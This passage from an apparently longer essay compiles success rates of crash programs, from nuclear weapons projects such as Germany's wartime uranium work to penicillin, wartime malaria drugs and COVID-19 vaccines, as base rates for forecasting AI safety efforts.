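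The second coder is there to catch judgments that seem obvious to the first. In *Strategic Gossip*, Bollfrass compared how the main studies of nuclear proliferation had coded West Germany and found that they contradicted one another about whether it had ever pursued a bomb. In 1969, after French officials warned of West German ambitions, British analysts spent months looking for a military program and found no evidence of one. Bollfrass and a co-author, Darren Lim, think some scholars nevertheless coded one because they reported only confirming evidence, mistook joint projects with allies for an independent ambition, and combined intentions from the 1950s with technical abilities that West Germany acquired a decade later. Researchers will probably do worse with Libya or North Korea if they can't agree about an open democracy with accessible archives.

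It helps to measure how much two coders agree beyond chance. Suppose they sort 40 candidate programs and agree on 34. If each admits half of the candidates, they would agree on about 20 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the remaining 20 on which they agree, here 14/20, or 0.7. A low kappa usually means the inclusion rule is vague, and the compiler should rewrite it before calculating any success rate. Ideally the second coder would see only documents from before the outcome, but this is hard to arrange for nuclear weapons because every coder knows which countries have them.

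Two coders can agree and both be wrong, so the reasons for their coding decisions need to be public. The appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) is a good model. It sets out general coding rules, then explains each decision country by country, with citations.

### What the lists contain

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans lists 17 projects, based on a widely used list by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way with a few corrections. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Of the ten that began from 1970 on, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria gave up or had to stop, and Iran's project was unresolved when Hymans wrote.

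Hymans set out to explain this decline, which is the opposite of what most experts had expected. He quotes two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough determination could have a bomb in less than three years. None of the 17 projects was that fast. The American one took three years, successful projects that began before 1970 averaged about seven, and later successes averaged about 17. Hymans blames management, arguing that projects work when leaders respect the professionalism of their scientists, and that leaders of states with weak institutions tend to interfere.

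Jo and Gartzke's list includes 12 programs that began before 1970. Five of them, in Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan, never produced a bomb. Six or seven succeeded, depending on how India is counted. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorized an explosives project there in 1964, his successor Indira Gandhi revoked it in 1966, and she authorized another in 1972. A compiler can treat this as one program that eventually succeeded or as a failure followed by a success.

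Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) has the broadest list, with 31 states that at least explored the possibility of a weapons program. Ten of them acquired deliverable weapons. The number that launched a program is uncertain. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published the paper, gives it as 17. The James Martin Center, the other institution behind the paper, gives 16 in its summary, as does Gudbergsdottir in an article for Bleek's institute that draws on the paper's introduction.

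The table shows how many programs on each list succeeded. It counts North Korea as a success throughout, although Jo and Gartzke published their codebook before North Korea's first successful test, and it counts Iran as not having succeeded.

| List | Began before 1970 | Began from 1970 on | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 7 of 7 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, one entry per country | 7 of 12 | 3 of 9 | 10 of 21 (48%) |
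| Jo and Gartzke, restarts as separate entries | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Bleek, states that launched | | | 10 of 16 or 17 (59–63%) |
| Bleek, states that explored | | | 10 of 31 (32%) |

Every row has ten successes, and the rows differ only in how many failures they include. This is what one would expect if abandoned programs are easier to overlook, or to exclude by definition, than programs that produced a bomb.

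The extra failures also weaken the trend that Hymans wanted to explain. On his list, the success rate falls from 100 percent for early projects to 30 percent for later ones. On Jo and Gartzke's list, with one entry per country, it falls from 58 percent to 33 percent. Hymans notes that other lists of dedicated projects show the same basic trends, and the early success rate is still higher here, but with so few cases the decline might be due to chance. If the start date made no difference, at least seven of the ten successes on Jo and Gartzke's list would be projects begun before 1970 about a quarter of the time. All seven early projects on Hymans's list would be among its ten successes less than 1 percent of the time.

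Jo and Gartzke's list is also incomplete. It omits Libya, whose project lasted 33 years by Hymans's dates, and it was compiled before Syria's project became known. They mention Levite, who counts several more countries as having tried and given up, including Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland. Eight of these are missing from their list. Adding them would lower the overall success rate from 48 to 34 percent, about the same as for Bleek's 31 explorers.

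Hymans warns that all such lists are quite unreliable, because governments still keep secrets and scholars define and apply their categories poorly. Some of his own entries are doubtful. Nobody is sure what Syria's program was for or whether the Israeli air strike of 2007 ended it. India's project of 1964 to 1974 officially aimed at a "peaceful nuclear explosive," not a weapon. He removed Argentina, which Singh and Way had listed, because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. Jo and Gartzke list an Argentine program from 1976 to 1990.

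### The Yugoslav footnote

Another of Hymans's corrections, explained in a footnote, shows how selection on the outcome can enter a careful list. Singh and Way distinguish states that "pursued" nuclear weapons from those that merely "explored" them, and they put Yugoslavia among the explorers. But in 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, President Josip Broz Tito ordered his generals to start a weapons project, which Hymans says clearly meets Singh and Way's own criteria for pursuit. He writes that they appear to have downgraded the case "because it never amounted to anything," which he considers exactly the reason to study it.

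Jo and Gartzke handle the same order in another way. They have an early Yugoslav program that ended in 1963 and a second one that began in 1982, when a new defense secretary took office and a dedicated project got under way. The eight years after Tito's order, in which the generals didn't deliver, are missing. (They also give both 1948 and 1953 as the start of the early program, which a second coder would probably have noticed.)

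Moving Yugoslavia from one category to the other has little effect by itself. Without it, Hymans's success rate for projects from 1970 on would be three in nine, or 33 percent, instead of 30 percent. But scholars may have downgraded other failures for the same reason. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, defines considering nuclear weapons as exploring the idea or building up nuclear abilities "without launching a dedicated program." Whether a program was dedicated is a matter of judgment, and one that stalled will look less dedicated than one that produced a bomb. If leaders in five of the 14 states that Bleek counts as having explored but not launched had in fact given an order like Tito's, the success rate among launches would fall from ten in 17, or 59 percent, to ten in 22, or 45 percent.

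A compiler can guard against this by asking whether each doubtful failure would be on the list if the same order and funding had led to a bomb. Yugoslavia's program obviously would be, but Germany's is harder to decide.

### The German program

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. By the following April, other scientists had written to the authorities about it. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how their letters started two rival efforts. The physicist Abraham Esau led one under the Reich Research Council, a civilian body, and the physicist Kurt Diebner led the other at the army's ordnance office. When war broke out in September 1939, the army told Esau to stop and took his uranium. It recruited leading scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, and soon afterward took over a physics institute in Berlin. *The Peculiarities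 of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) calls Diebner's section the world's first military office for nuclear power. By comparison, the American government spent $6,000 that autumn on graphite and other supplies for the physicist Enrico Fermi.

Heisenberg reported in December 1939 that fission had two possible uses. A reactor could produce energy from ordinary uranium if another material, called a moderator, slowed the neutrons that split the atoms. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely difficult to separate. In 1940 it became clear that a reactor would also produce a new element, later called plutonium, that could serve as an explosive and that chemists could separate more easily.

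The Germans could use either graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water, as a moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons traveled in graphite before it absorbed them. He got about 35 centimeters and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The correct figure for pure graphite is about 50 centimeters, and Fermi's team used graphite successfully. Reed called Bothe's result an experimental error with profound consequences. More recently, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which Reed co-wrote, accepts newer findings that Bothe measured correctly but that German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite.

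Either way, the program depended on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway. The plant first made ten kilograms a month, then eventually 180 after a German chemist improved the process. In 1942 Heisenberg and a colleague estimated that a working reactor would need about five tons, which would have taken the plant more than two years even at the higher rate. The Allies repeatedly attacked the supply. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists a failed British commando raid in 1942, an air raid in November 1943 that set production back by a few months, and the sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in 1944. Disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents held up an effort to build a plant in Germany, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*.

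The important decisions came in the winter of 1941–42, after the German advance on Moscow failed. On December 5, 1941, the army's research chief told the institutes that the army could justify the work only if they were certain of an application "in the foreseeable future." Popp and de Klerk put "the foreseeable future" at nine months. The army then cut its funding and handed control back to the Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany couldn't produce a bomb because nobody had a way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor in Berlin, but no bomb program.

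The United States made the opposite decision in the same months. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told Roosevelt's advisers that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, as long as Speer and his physicists expected a German bomb to take. Roosevelt accepted the recommendations. When he heard in March 1942 that the work was going well, he replied that time was "very much of the essence." Still, he was prepared to wait, whereas the German army wanted results within nine months.

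By then the difference in size was already growing. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German program employed fewer than 100 people, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. The Manhattan Project had 125,000 workers at its peak. Heisenberg's reactor group in Leipzig consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife Klara (a lawyer), and a technician. Even under army management, the Berlin institute lost ten of its younger employees to military service in 1941.

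The whole German program cost about ten million marks from 1939 to 1945. Popp and de Klerk convert this to $2 million, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. At the 1940 exchange rate that Popp and colleagues use, it would be $4 million, or a five-hundredth. A comparison within Germany avoids exchange rates. The V-2 rocket program, which Speer launched only after concluding that a bomb was hopeless, cost two billion marks, 200 times as much as the uranium work. It also used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced laborers, of whom about a third died.

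Research continued on this small scale after 1942. Reed counts about 20 German "piles," experimental assemblies of uranium and moderator from which reactors developed, compared with about 60 in the United States. For a while the Germans kept up. In the spring of 1942 the Leipzig group built a pile that gave off more neutrons than its source supplied, at about the time Fermi's team was getting encouraging results in Chicago. A hydrogen explosion destroyed the Leipzig pile that June, and Fermi achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December.

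The Germans also remained divided. Diebner's group arranged its uranium in cubes suspended in the moderator and got better results than Heisenberg's group, which preferred flat plates. The two groups competed for scarce uranium and heavy water, but nobody forced them to merge, and Heisenberg's team was still building plate designs in late 1944.

The last experiment took place in a former wine cellar in Haigerloch, a village in southern Germany, after the Berlin group had fled the capital in January 1945. The scientists hung 664 of Diebner's cubes on 78 wires and pumped in 1.5 tons of heavy water while watching the neutron count. The only safety device was a block of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, which someone could throw in if the reaction got out of control. The count rose, but the reaction did not become self-sustaining even with the tank full, and the team estimated that the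 pile would have to be 50 percent larger.

In 2009 Italian engineers simulated the Haigerloch pile with modern software. They found that each generation of neutrons would have been only about 85 percent as large as the one before, and that the uranium cubes were too close together for the heavy water to slow the neutrons properly. American troops reached the village on April 23, 1945, and blew up the cave the next day. After more than five years, German scientists still hadn't produced the self-sustaining chain reaction that Fermi achieved in 1942, and they had barely begun to think about the bomb itself.

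### Why historians disagree

Historians accept that Germany was nowhere near a bomb and that its government never paid for an industrial effort. They argue mainly about what the scientists were trying to do. Popular accounts vary much more, from the claim that the German program didn't exist to the claim that the Americans got their bomb by stealing Germany's. *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) traces the confusion to decades of political use of the subject, and reproduces an August 1945 newspaper story that already exaggerated how close Germany had come.

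Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, thinks the German scientists were working on weapons as well as energy. The research had low priority while Germany was winning quick victories and didn't need powerful new weapons. The review in the winter of 1941–42 then made clear that a German bomb would come too late to affect the war. The scientists kept going because the Americans seemed to be working on one too. Walker says that whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state didn't attempt the huge industrial effort that a bomb required, but the scientists did as much as they could with what they had.

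Popp and colleagues reject the second half of that answer. They point out that the army's long report of February 1942 praises the new explosive, element 94, in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters describe no work on it. Nobody in the program studied how a bomb would function, either. In Britain, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out the essentials in a few days in early 1940. Their memorandum gave British officials a basis for a decision, and German officials never had an equivalent. Popp and colleagues conclude that the German bomb program "was never started," rather than started and failed.

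Popp and de Klerk had gone further in 2023. They argued that the scientists, and even the army's ordnance office, deliberately avoided progress so that politicians wouldn't become interested in a bomb. As evidence, they note that the scientists never asked for more money or staff in their secret reports, and that the reactor experiments stayed too small for a chain reaction. But a minor academic project in a country short of materials would look much the same. The 2026 article is more cautious about the physicists' motives, saying "we will never know." In his earlier history, Reed dismissed the scientists' claim to have held back on principle as a self-serving story they developed after hearing about Hiroshima.

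*Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025) is an admiring review of Walker's book that disputes one of its comparisons. Walker wrote that in the summer of 1942 neither Heisenberg nor anyone in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics. Reed replies that three Allied reports from 1940 and 1941 had already covered how much material a bomb needs, how to set it off and how powerful it would be. He seems to be right, though knowing the physics would have been of limited use to a government that had decided not to pay for the factories.

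*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), a more sympathetic account of Heisenberg, holds that he had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime. On this view there was a "military project," which the government abandoned in 1942 as useless for winning the war. Germany would then have had a program that started and stopped, which differs from both Walker's answer and Popp's.

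### Japan's two projects

Japan had an army project and a navy project. The army gave the problem to the physicist Yoshio Nishina in 1940 and authorized research the next year. At the beginning of 1943, War Minister Hideki Tojo ordered the army to speed up. Nishina's team chose thermal diffusion to separate uranium-235 that March, and in April it concluded that Japan could make a bomb. The navy turned its own research into a weapons project, "F-go," in May. Both projects ended with the war without producing a bomb.

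Nishina's method was a poor choice. German chemists had stopped using it on uranium in 1941 because it separated the two isotopes much less well than they had hoped, and the Manhattan Project later used it only for a very slight initial enrichment. Jo and Gartzke count Japan as one program running from 1943 to 1945. Counting each organization's effort separately would add a second failure, but would also require splitting up other countries' programs.

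### Failed or never launched?

Jo and Gartzke list Germany as a program that began in 1941, citing a patent for "nuclear reactor-bombs" that an army weapons office issued that year. Their rule requires the highest decision maker to authorize the program, and the patent doesn't show that Hitler did. Japan fits the rule better, because the order came from a senior minister.

There are still reasons to call the German effort a failed program. The army took it over in wartime, seized an institute for it and knew it might lead to a powerful explosive. Excluding it also looks suspiciously like what Singh and Way did with Yugoslavia. But Tito ordered a bomb to be built, whereas no German leader is known to have done so, and Speer, when asked, approved a reactor bunker.

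The definition of a crash program is a clearer test, because it requires exceptional money, people and priority. Germany gave fission none of these, since it spent 200 times as much on rockets and drafted the institute's young physicists. This judgment doesn't depend on hindsight. Peierls, who read German scientific journals for the British during the first years of the war, recalled concluding that "Germany had no crash program" and no large project that needed many scientists. Even if those 100 people had produced a bomb, theirs would have been an astonishing success by a small research group, not a crash program.

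On balance, Germany considered a crash program and decided against one. Readers who disagree can use the left-hand column of the following table. In the third row, India's first project counts as a failure. The last row shows which of the five countries that began programs during the war (Britain, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States) had built its own bomb by the end of it.

| Programs | Germany counted as a failure | Germany left out |
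|---|---|---|
| Hymans, before 1970 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, before 1970 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, before 1970, India's first project a failure | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Jo and Gartzke, all years, one entry per country | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Wartime starts, bomb before the war ended | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Including Germany changes the success rate by at most 12 percentage points, and by only two on the largest list. The other four early failures matter far more. Even without Germany, including Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan lowers the early success rate from 100 percent to 64. Historians have written many books about Heisenberg, but studying Sweden's program, which ran from 1946 to 1969, would be more useful for estimating a base rate.

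The same test of money and priority has to apply to every program. A compiler who excludes Germany because its program was small must also check whether Sweden, Taiwan and South Africa spent enough to be included. Some of them probably didn't, and because South Africa's program succeeded, the test could remove a success as well as failures. The lists of nuclear programs are therefore best used as a sampling frame for crash programs, not as finished reference classes, because they mix the Manhattan Project with programs that governments kept going at low intensity for decades.

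Germany is left out of the success rate, but it is still evidence about whether anyone launches an effort at all, which was Ajeya Cotra's main worry about AI safety. So are the other states on Bleek's list, where only 16 or 17 out of 31 went from exploring a bomb to launching a program. Companies deciding whether to move staff to safety work face very different incentives, so the figure of just over half can't be used to forecast what they will do, but it does show that serious interest often doesn't lead to a program.

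A country's whole nuclear program can also be too large a unit, because it may contain a separate crash program. Hibbs's review of Hymans's book describes one in Iraq. Iraq had been working toward a bomb for years when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Two weeks later Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein who ran the project, launched a crash program to finish one. Kamel had already switched the project to a new enrichment method, gas centrifuges, and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. American aircraft bombed many of Iraq's nuclear sites during the war, and when it ended in 1991 the centrifuge effort had not accumulated any enriched uranium.

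That effort lasted about half a year, which makes it closer in length to an AI safety period than almost anything else in the nuclear record. But Hymans's list and Jo and Gartzke's list each have a single entry for Iraq, one covering nine years and the other 29, so neither shows this effort separately. Anyone who lists it separately should also search the programs of the ten successful countries for similar last-minute pushes, because adding only the Iraqi one would bias the list toward failure.

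## Compiling a complete list: emergency drug and vaccine programs

Emergency drug and vaccine programs leave behind contracts, trial registrations and purchase orders, so they are easier to count than nuclear weapons programs, which are rare and which governments hide. A compiler who starts from those records can find the efforts that stalled as well as successes such as penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines.

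### Contracts, trial registries and purchase orders

In 1941 the US government created the Committee on Medical Research to pay scientists to solve the military's medical problems. The committee belonged to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that also ran the early research on the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat (2022) observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who treat the agency's approach as a template often invoke the Manhattan Project. The agency's medical work is more useful for estimating a base rate because it covered many problems at once and its records survive.

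Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, collected all 590 of the committee's contracts from the archives. The contracts cover subjects from penicillin, malaria and burns to motion sickness and the effects of thin air on pilots. Together they cost about $21 million, or $400 million in today's money, roughly the cost of four hours of military operations. All but two have a summary report that gives the subject, investigators, budget and dates.

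The military named its problems, scientists sent in proposals, and panels of medical researchers and officers graded the proposals. The committee usually followed the panels' advice, and later extended or ended projects as results came in. A contract is therefore evidence that a project looked promising at the start, whether or not it later succeeded.

Gross and Sampat call the committee's wartime record "mixed," although people mostly remember it for penicillin. They study what happened to science and the drug industry after the war, so they don't score each contract as a success or failure. Anyone who wanted a base rate would have to do that. The safest way would be to group the contracts by military need, using only their titles, and write down what would have met each need by the end of the war, before reading any results. About a quarter of the summary reports have no abstract, and dropping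 those contracts could reintroduce survivorship bias if scientists with disappointing results wrote less.

*Second World War and the Direction of Medical Innovation* instead uses historical accounts for its case studies of five major efforts: penicillin, antimalarials, vaccines, blood substitutes and hormones. These accounts give much more detail than a contract summary, but a list built from them includes only the efforts that historians thought worth writing about.

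Contract records also have gaps. Some companies that were already trying to synthesize penicillin signed contracts that carried no money, and many of the firms that supplied compounds for the malaria search signed no contract. A compiler who kept only contracts above a certain value would miss part of both efforts.

For recent programs, trial registries serve the same purpose. US law has required companies to register clinical trials since 2007. Before that, organizations tended to report the trials that went well, so older registry data must be supplemented with other sources. Government purchase orders are a third source, and the most convenient one for COVID-19 vaccines, because officials bought doses before the trials had finished.

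### Penicillin by fermentation and by synthesis

When the Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to the United States for help in July 1941, there were two possible ways to make penicillin in bulk. Companies could grow the mold that produces it and extract the drug, or chemists could work out the structure of the molecule and synthesize it from simpler chemicals. The leaders of the American program thought synthesis was more promising because they expected it to be cheaper and easier to scale up. Some people called mass production from mold "chimerical."

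Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, explains why synthesis was attractive. Batches of penicillin made from mold varied in purity, yields were low, and a pound of the pure drug still cost about $45,000 to make in April 1944. Chemists in Britain and the United States also thought they could synthesize the drug soon enough to be useful.

Growing penicillin from mold proved the more successful approach. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found better strains and learned to grow them throughout a tank of liquid instead of only on the surface. The War Production Board, which allocated industrial materials, approached 175 possible manufacturers and worked with 20. At the end of 1942, the country had enough penicillin for about 100 patients. Monthly output then rose from 425 million units in June 1943 to 117.5 billion a year later and almost 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a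 million units per patient, monthly output went from enough for 425 patients to enough for about 650,000.

The wartime effort to synthesize penicillin went badly, despite a strong team. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) lists Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and six other companies among the contractors, along with Cornell and the University of Michigan. In late 1943 Oxford chemists identified an unusual four-atom ring at the core of the molecule, but Merck's laboratories couldn't confirm it. British and American molds turned out to produce different kinds of penicillin. X-ray studies settled the structure only in January 1945. That December there was still no practical process, and the US government withdrew its support. The first complete synthesis came in 1957.

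Chemists did make a little synthetic penicillin before then. Time's *Man-Made Penicillin* describes how Vincent du Vigneaud's team repeatedly combined two breakdown products of the natural drug under different conditions. Some of the results killed germs weakly, and the team needed radioactive sulfur to help show that it had made real penicillin. The work would count as a success if the goal had been to prove that synthesis was possible, but it was useless for the actual goal of supplying an army.

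Swann noted that nearly all of the many histories of penicillin neglected the failed attempt to synthesize it. Someone compiling a list from those histories alone would have recorded one success and no failures.

Synthesis failed only in the sense that it missed its deadline. Gross and Sampat report that its chemistry helped later researchers develop the semisynthetic penicillins, which became some of the most important antibiotics of the following decades. But companies were wary of building fermentation plants that a chemical process might soon make obsolete. This allegedly slowed investment in fermentation, the method that worked, an effect that the synthesis program's budget doesn't include.

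Germany provides another counterpart, which shows that growing mold wasn't a sure route to success either. The Hoechst chemical works began work on penicillin in 1942, but according to Short, at the time of the Normandy landings in June 1944 it could make only enough to dust on superficial wounds.

### The search for a malaria drug

Japan's conquests cut the Allies off from almost all their quinine, the standard treatment for malaria, just as they prepared to fight in some of the most malarious places in the world. They had one synthetic substitute, Atabrine, which German chemists had put on the market in 1932. According to MIDRP, the US military's research program on infectious diseases, many soldiers didn't take it because it turned their skin yellow and Japanese propagandists claimed it caused impotence.

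The Committee on Medical Research looked for a better malaria drug. Coatney (1962) says in *Pitfalls in a Discovery* that the search screened some 16,000 compounds, mostly against malaria in birds, and tried about 80 of them against the human disease. (Gross and Sampat put the first figure at more than 14,000.) The best of them, chloroquine, was superior to Atabrine in every respect and became the leading malaria drug worldwide, but it arrived too late to help during the war.

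Coatney, who worked on malaria drugs at the National Institutes of Health, shows that much of this delay had nothing to do with chemistry. The Germans had made chloroquine in 1934 and dropped it as too toxic. They developed a close relative, Sontochin, and tested it on more than 1,100 patients by the end of 1939. Their American partner, the Winthrop Chemical Company, made a small amount of it in October 1940. By January 1941 a researcher at the Rockefeller Foundation had found that it worked against malaria in canaries.

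Winthrop didn't pass this result on for almost two years, because drug companies wanted protection for their commercial secrets before they would share compounds. The companies agreed on terms in November 1942. A panel discussed Sontochin the following January and wanted more work on it. But its chairman misread the drug's structure, mistook it for a member of a different chemical family, and wrote that no more of that kind were needed, and the data stayed in an open file.

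In May 1943 a French doctor, Jean Schneider, gave American officers in Algiers 5,000 tablets of Sontochin and the records of his trials in Tunisia. The drug and the records became separated in Washington, so members of the malaria committee thought the tablets were an unidentified drug captured from the enemy. Chemists had to work out its structure. In November 1943 the committee learned that the compound was already in its own files, and Coatney describes the reaction as "havoc bordering on hysteria."

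Almost three years had passed since the canary test. Coatney thinks Winthrop's silence was almost unavoidable, given the commercial interests at stake. The chairman's mistake could more easily have been avoided, and it wasted most of 1943. Sontochin turned out to be no better than Atabrine in people, so the main loss was the delay in examining related compounds, including chloroquine.

*Psychiatric effects of malaria and anti-malarial drugs*, a review, says that American researchers investigated chloroquine only after the discovery in Tunisia drew their attention to Sontochin. Coatney gives the Americans more credit. He writes that a chemist named K. Blanchard had been urging colleagues to study this family of compounds, and had picked out the variant with chlorine in the same position as in chloroquine. Nobody was interested until Blanchard raised the idea again in the spring of 1943, at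 about the time Schneider handed over his tablets.

Meanwhile, the forces solved their problem with Atabrine, an older drug. Researchers worked out a better dosing schedule, trials in the United States and Australia showed that daily use prevented malaria, and commanders then made soldiers take it. Malaria fell sharply in 1944. The military needed to keep its troops free of malaria, and a compiler who recorded that as the goal would enter a success, but one who recorded the goal as "find a better drug than Atabrine" would have to enter a failure.

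### COVID-19 vaccines

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, and by mid-August it had committed about $11 billion to six vaccine candidates:

| Candidate | Early US commitment | US emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | $2.0 billion | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | February 27, 2021 |
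| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 13, 2022 |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | $1.2 billion | None (Britain authorized it on December 30, 2020) |
| Sanofi–GSK | $2.1 billion | None (the European Union approved a later version in November 2022) |

If the deadline is the end of January 2021, two of the six succeeded in the United States, or 33 percent. Moving the deadline back a month raises the figure to 50 percent, as does keeping the January deadline and counting Britain's authorization of the AstraZeneca vaccine. All six eventually won approval somewhere, but approvals from the last two years of that record would not have helped someone who needed a vaccine in the first winter.

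The choice of denominator matters just as much. Officials had picked the six from 14 promising candidates, which they had drawn from more than 100 in development. Two successes out of 14 is 14 percent. Pfizer paid for its own development and received only an advance order from the government, so counting only candidates developed with public money would leave one success among five, or 20 percent.

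Some candidates outside the six received much less attention. The government gave Merck about $38 million for one vaccine, but in January 2021 the company dropped it and another because they produced weak immune responses. Australia's University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020, after volunteers who received it got false positives on HIV tests. CureVac, a German company that used the same basic technology as Pfizer and Moderna, reported in June 2021 that its vaccine was less than 50 percent effective, and withdrew it that October.

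Even Warp Speed as a whole is harder to score than its reputation suggests, because its stated goal changed. In mid-2020 officials spoke of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. Later statements kept the 300 million figure but promised only the first doses by then. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of that January, which met the later goal but fell far short of the earlier one. Most people would call the program a success either way, with good reason, but a compiler who judges Warp Speed by its revised goal has to judge failed programs by their revised goals too.

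### Antiviral drugs and the AIDS vaccine

Progress on drugs against the virus was slower, and the early results were worse. In March 2020 US regulators authorized hydroxychloroquine, a close relative of the wartime malaria drug. They revoked the authorization in June after trials found no benefit. A compiler who counted the first authorization as success would have recorded hydroxychloroquine as a success achieved in about two weeks.

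Remdesivir, which its maker had already tested against Ebola, received authorization in May 2020 but had little or no effect on deaths in a later large international trial. The two pills that patients could take at home, Pfizer's Paxlovid and Merck's molnupiravir, followed in December 2021, about 21 months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. A rival pill from Roche and Atea had failed its main test that October. A list with a 12-month deadline would therefore include one modestly useful drug, and extending the deadline to 24 months would raise the count to three.

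In June 2021 the US government announced a $3.2 billion program to find antiviral drugs for COVID-19 and future pandemics. The following year the National Institutes of Health awarded $577 million to nine research centers. In March 2025 it canceled their grants, saying the pandemic was over, before any of the centers had brought a drug to market. In an estimate of how often emergency programs deliver, this one counts as a failure, even though the cancellation isn't evidence that the chemistry was too hard. Loss of urgency after a crisis passes is a common reason such programs end.

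The longest-running failure is the search for an AIDS vaccine. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often remember this as a promise of a finished vaccine within two years. The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped, and more than 40 years after her announcement there is still no approved vaccine.

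Lo, Siah and Wong (2020), in *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs*, counted 280 HIV vaccine efforts that had ended by January 2020, 144 with a company involved and 136 without. None had led to an approved vaccine.

Heckler's announcement set a deadline but came with far less money than Warp Speed had, so a strict rule might exclude the AIDS vaccine effort as it stood in 1984, just as it would exclude the German uranium work.

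### Why a portfolio can succeed when most candidates fail

These cases give very different success rates depending on whether one counts candidates or programs:

| Program and deadline | Candidates | Succeeded in time | Success per candidate | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin for US forces, end of the war | 2 methods | 1 | 50% | Succeeded |
| Malaria drug for US forces, end of the war | About 80 drugs tried in people | 1 | About 1% | Succeeded |
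| US COVID-19 vaccine, end of January 2021 | 6 | 2 | 33% | Succeeded |
| AIDS vaccine ready for US trials, April 1986 | None in trials | 0 | n/a | Failed |

About four of the 88 candidates, or 5 percent, succeeded in time, compared with three of the four programs. Neither figure is a base rate, because these are famous programs that were not drawn from a sampling frame. A complete list would probably also show a higher success rate for programs than for candidates, because a program needs only one candidate to work.

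Suppose a program has *n* candidates, each with a chance *q* of succeeding by the deadline, and that one candidate's failure makes no other's more likely. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P(program succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a program has 20 candidates, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, it has an 88 percent chance of at least one success, even though an average of 18 candidates will fail.

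The weak point is the assumption that candidates fail independently. Candidates for the same disease face the same virus, often use the same methods, and may all depend on an idea that turns out to be wrong. One simple way to allow for this is to suppose that there is a chance *s* that the problem can be solved at all by the deadline with current methods. If it can't, every candidate fails. If it can, each has an independent chance *r*. The formula becomes

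P(program succeeds) = *s* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*]

If *s* is 50 percent and *r* is 20 percent, each candidate has a 10 percent overall chance of success. For a program with ten candidates, the first formula gives a 65 percent chance of success and the second gives 45 percent. With 50 candidates, the first figure is above 99 percent, but the second cannot exceed 50 percent however many candidates there are.

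HIV vaccine efforts seem to have failed mainly because of shared obstacles. If each of the 280 efforts had had even a 2 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that all of them would fail would have been about 0.3 percent. COVID-19 vaccines were nearly the opposite. The virus had a surface protein that made a good target, and several quite different technologies could target it. Operation Warp Speed spread its six candidates over three of these technologies, which gave some protection against a flaw in any one.

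The wartime penicillin effort used a similar hedge, but with only two methods, fermentation and chemical synthesis. Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, said that synthesis might make the fermentation plants obsolete, "but it may not," and that the problem was too important to neglect any lead. If he had backed only synthesis, which he and his colleagues thought more likely to work, there would have been far less penicillin by 1945.

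Someone forecasting whether a particular alignment method will work within a year therefore needs a candidate-level rate. The program-level rate applies to forecasts of whether a well-funded effort with several methods will produce at least one that works, but the forecaster also needs some idea of how likely the methods are to fail together.

### Success rates for ordinary drug development

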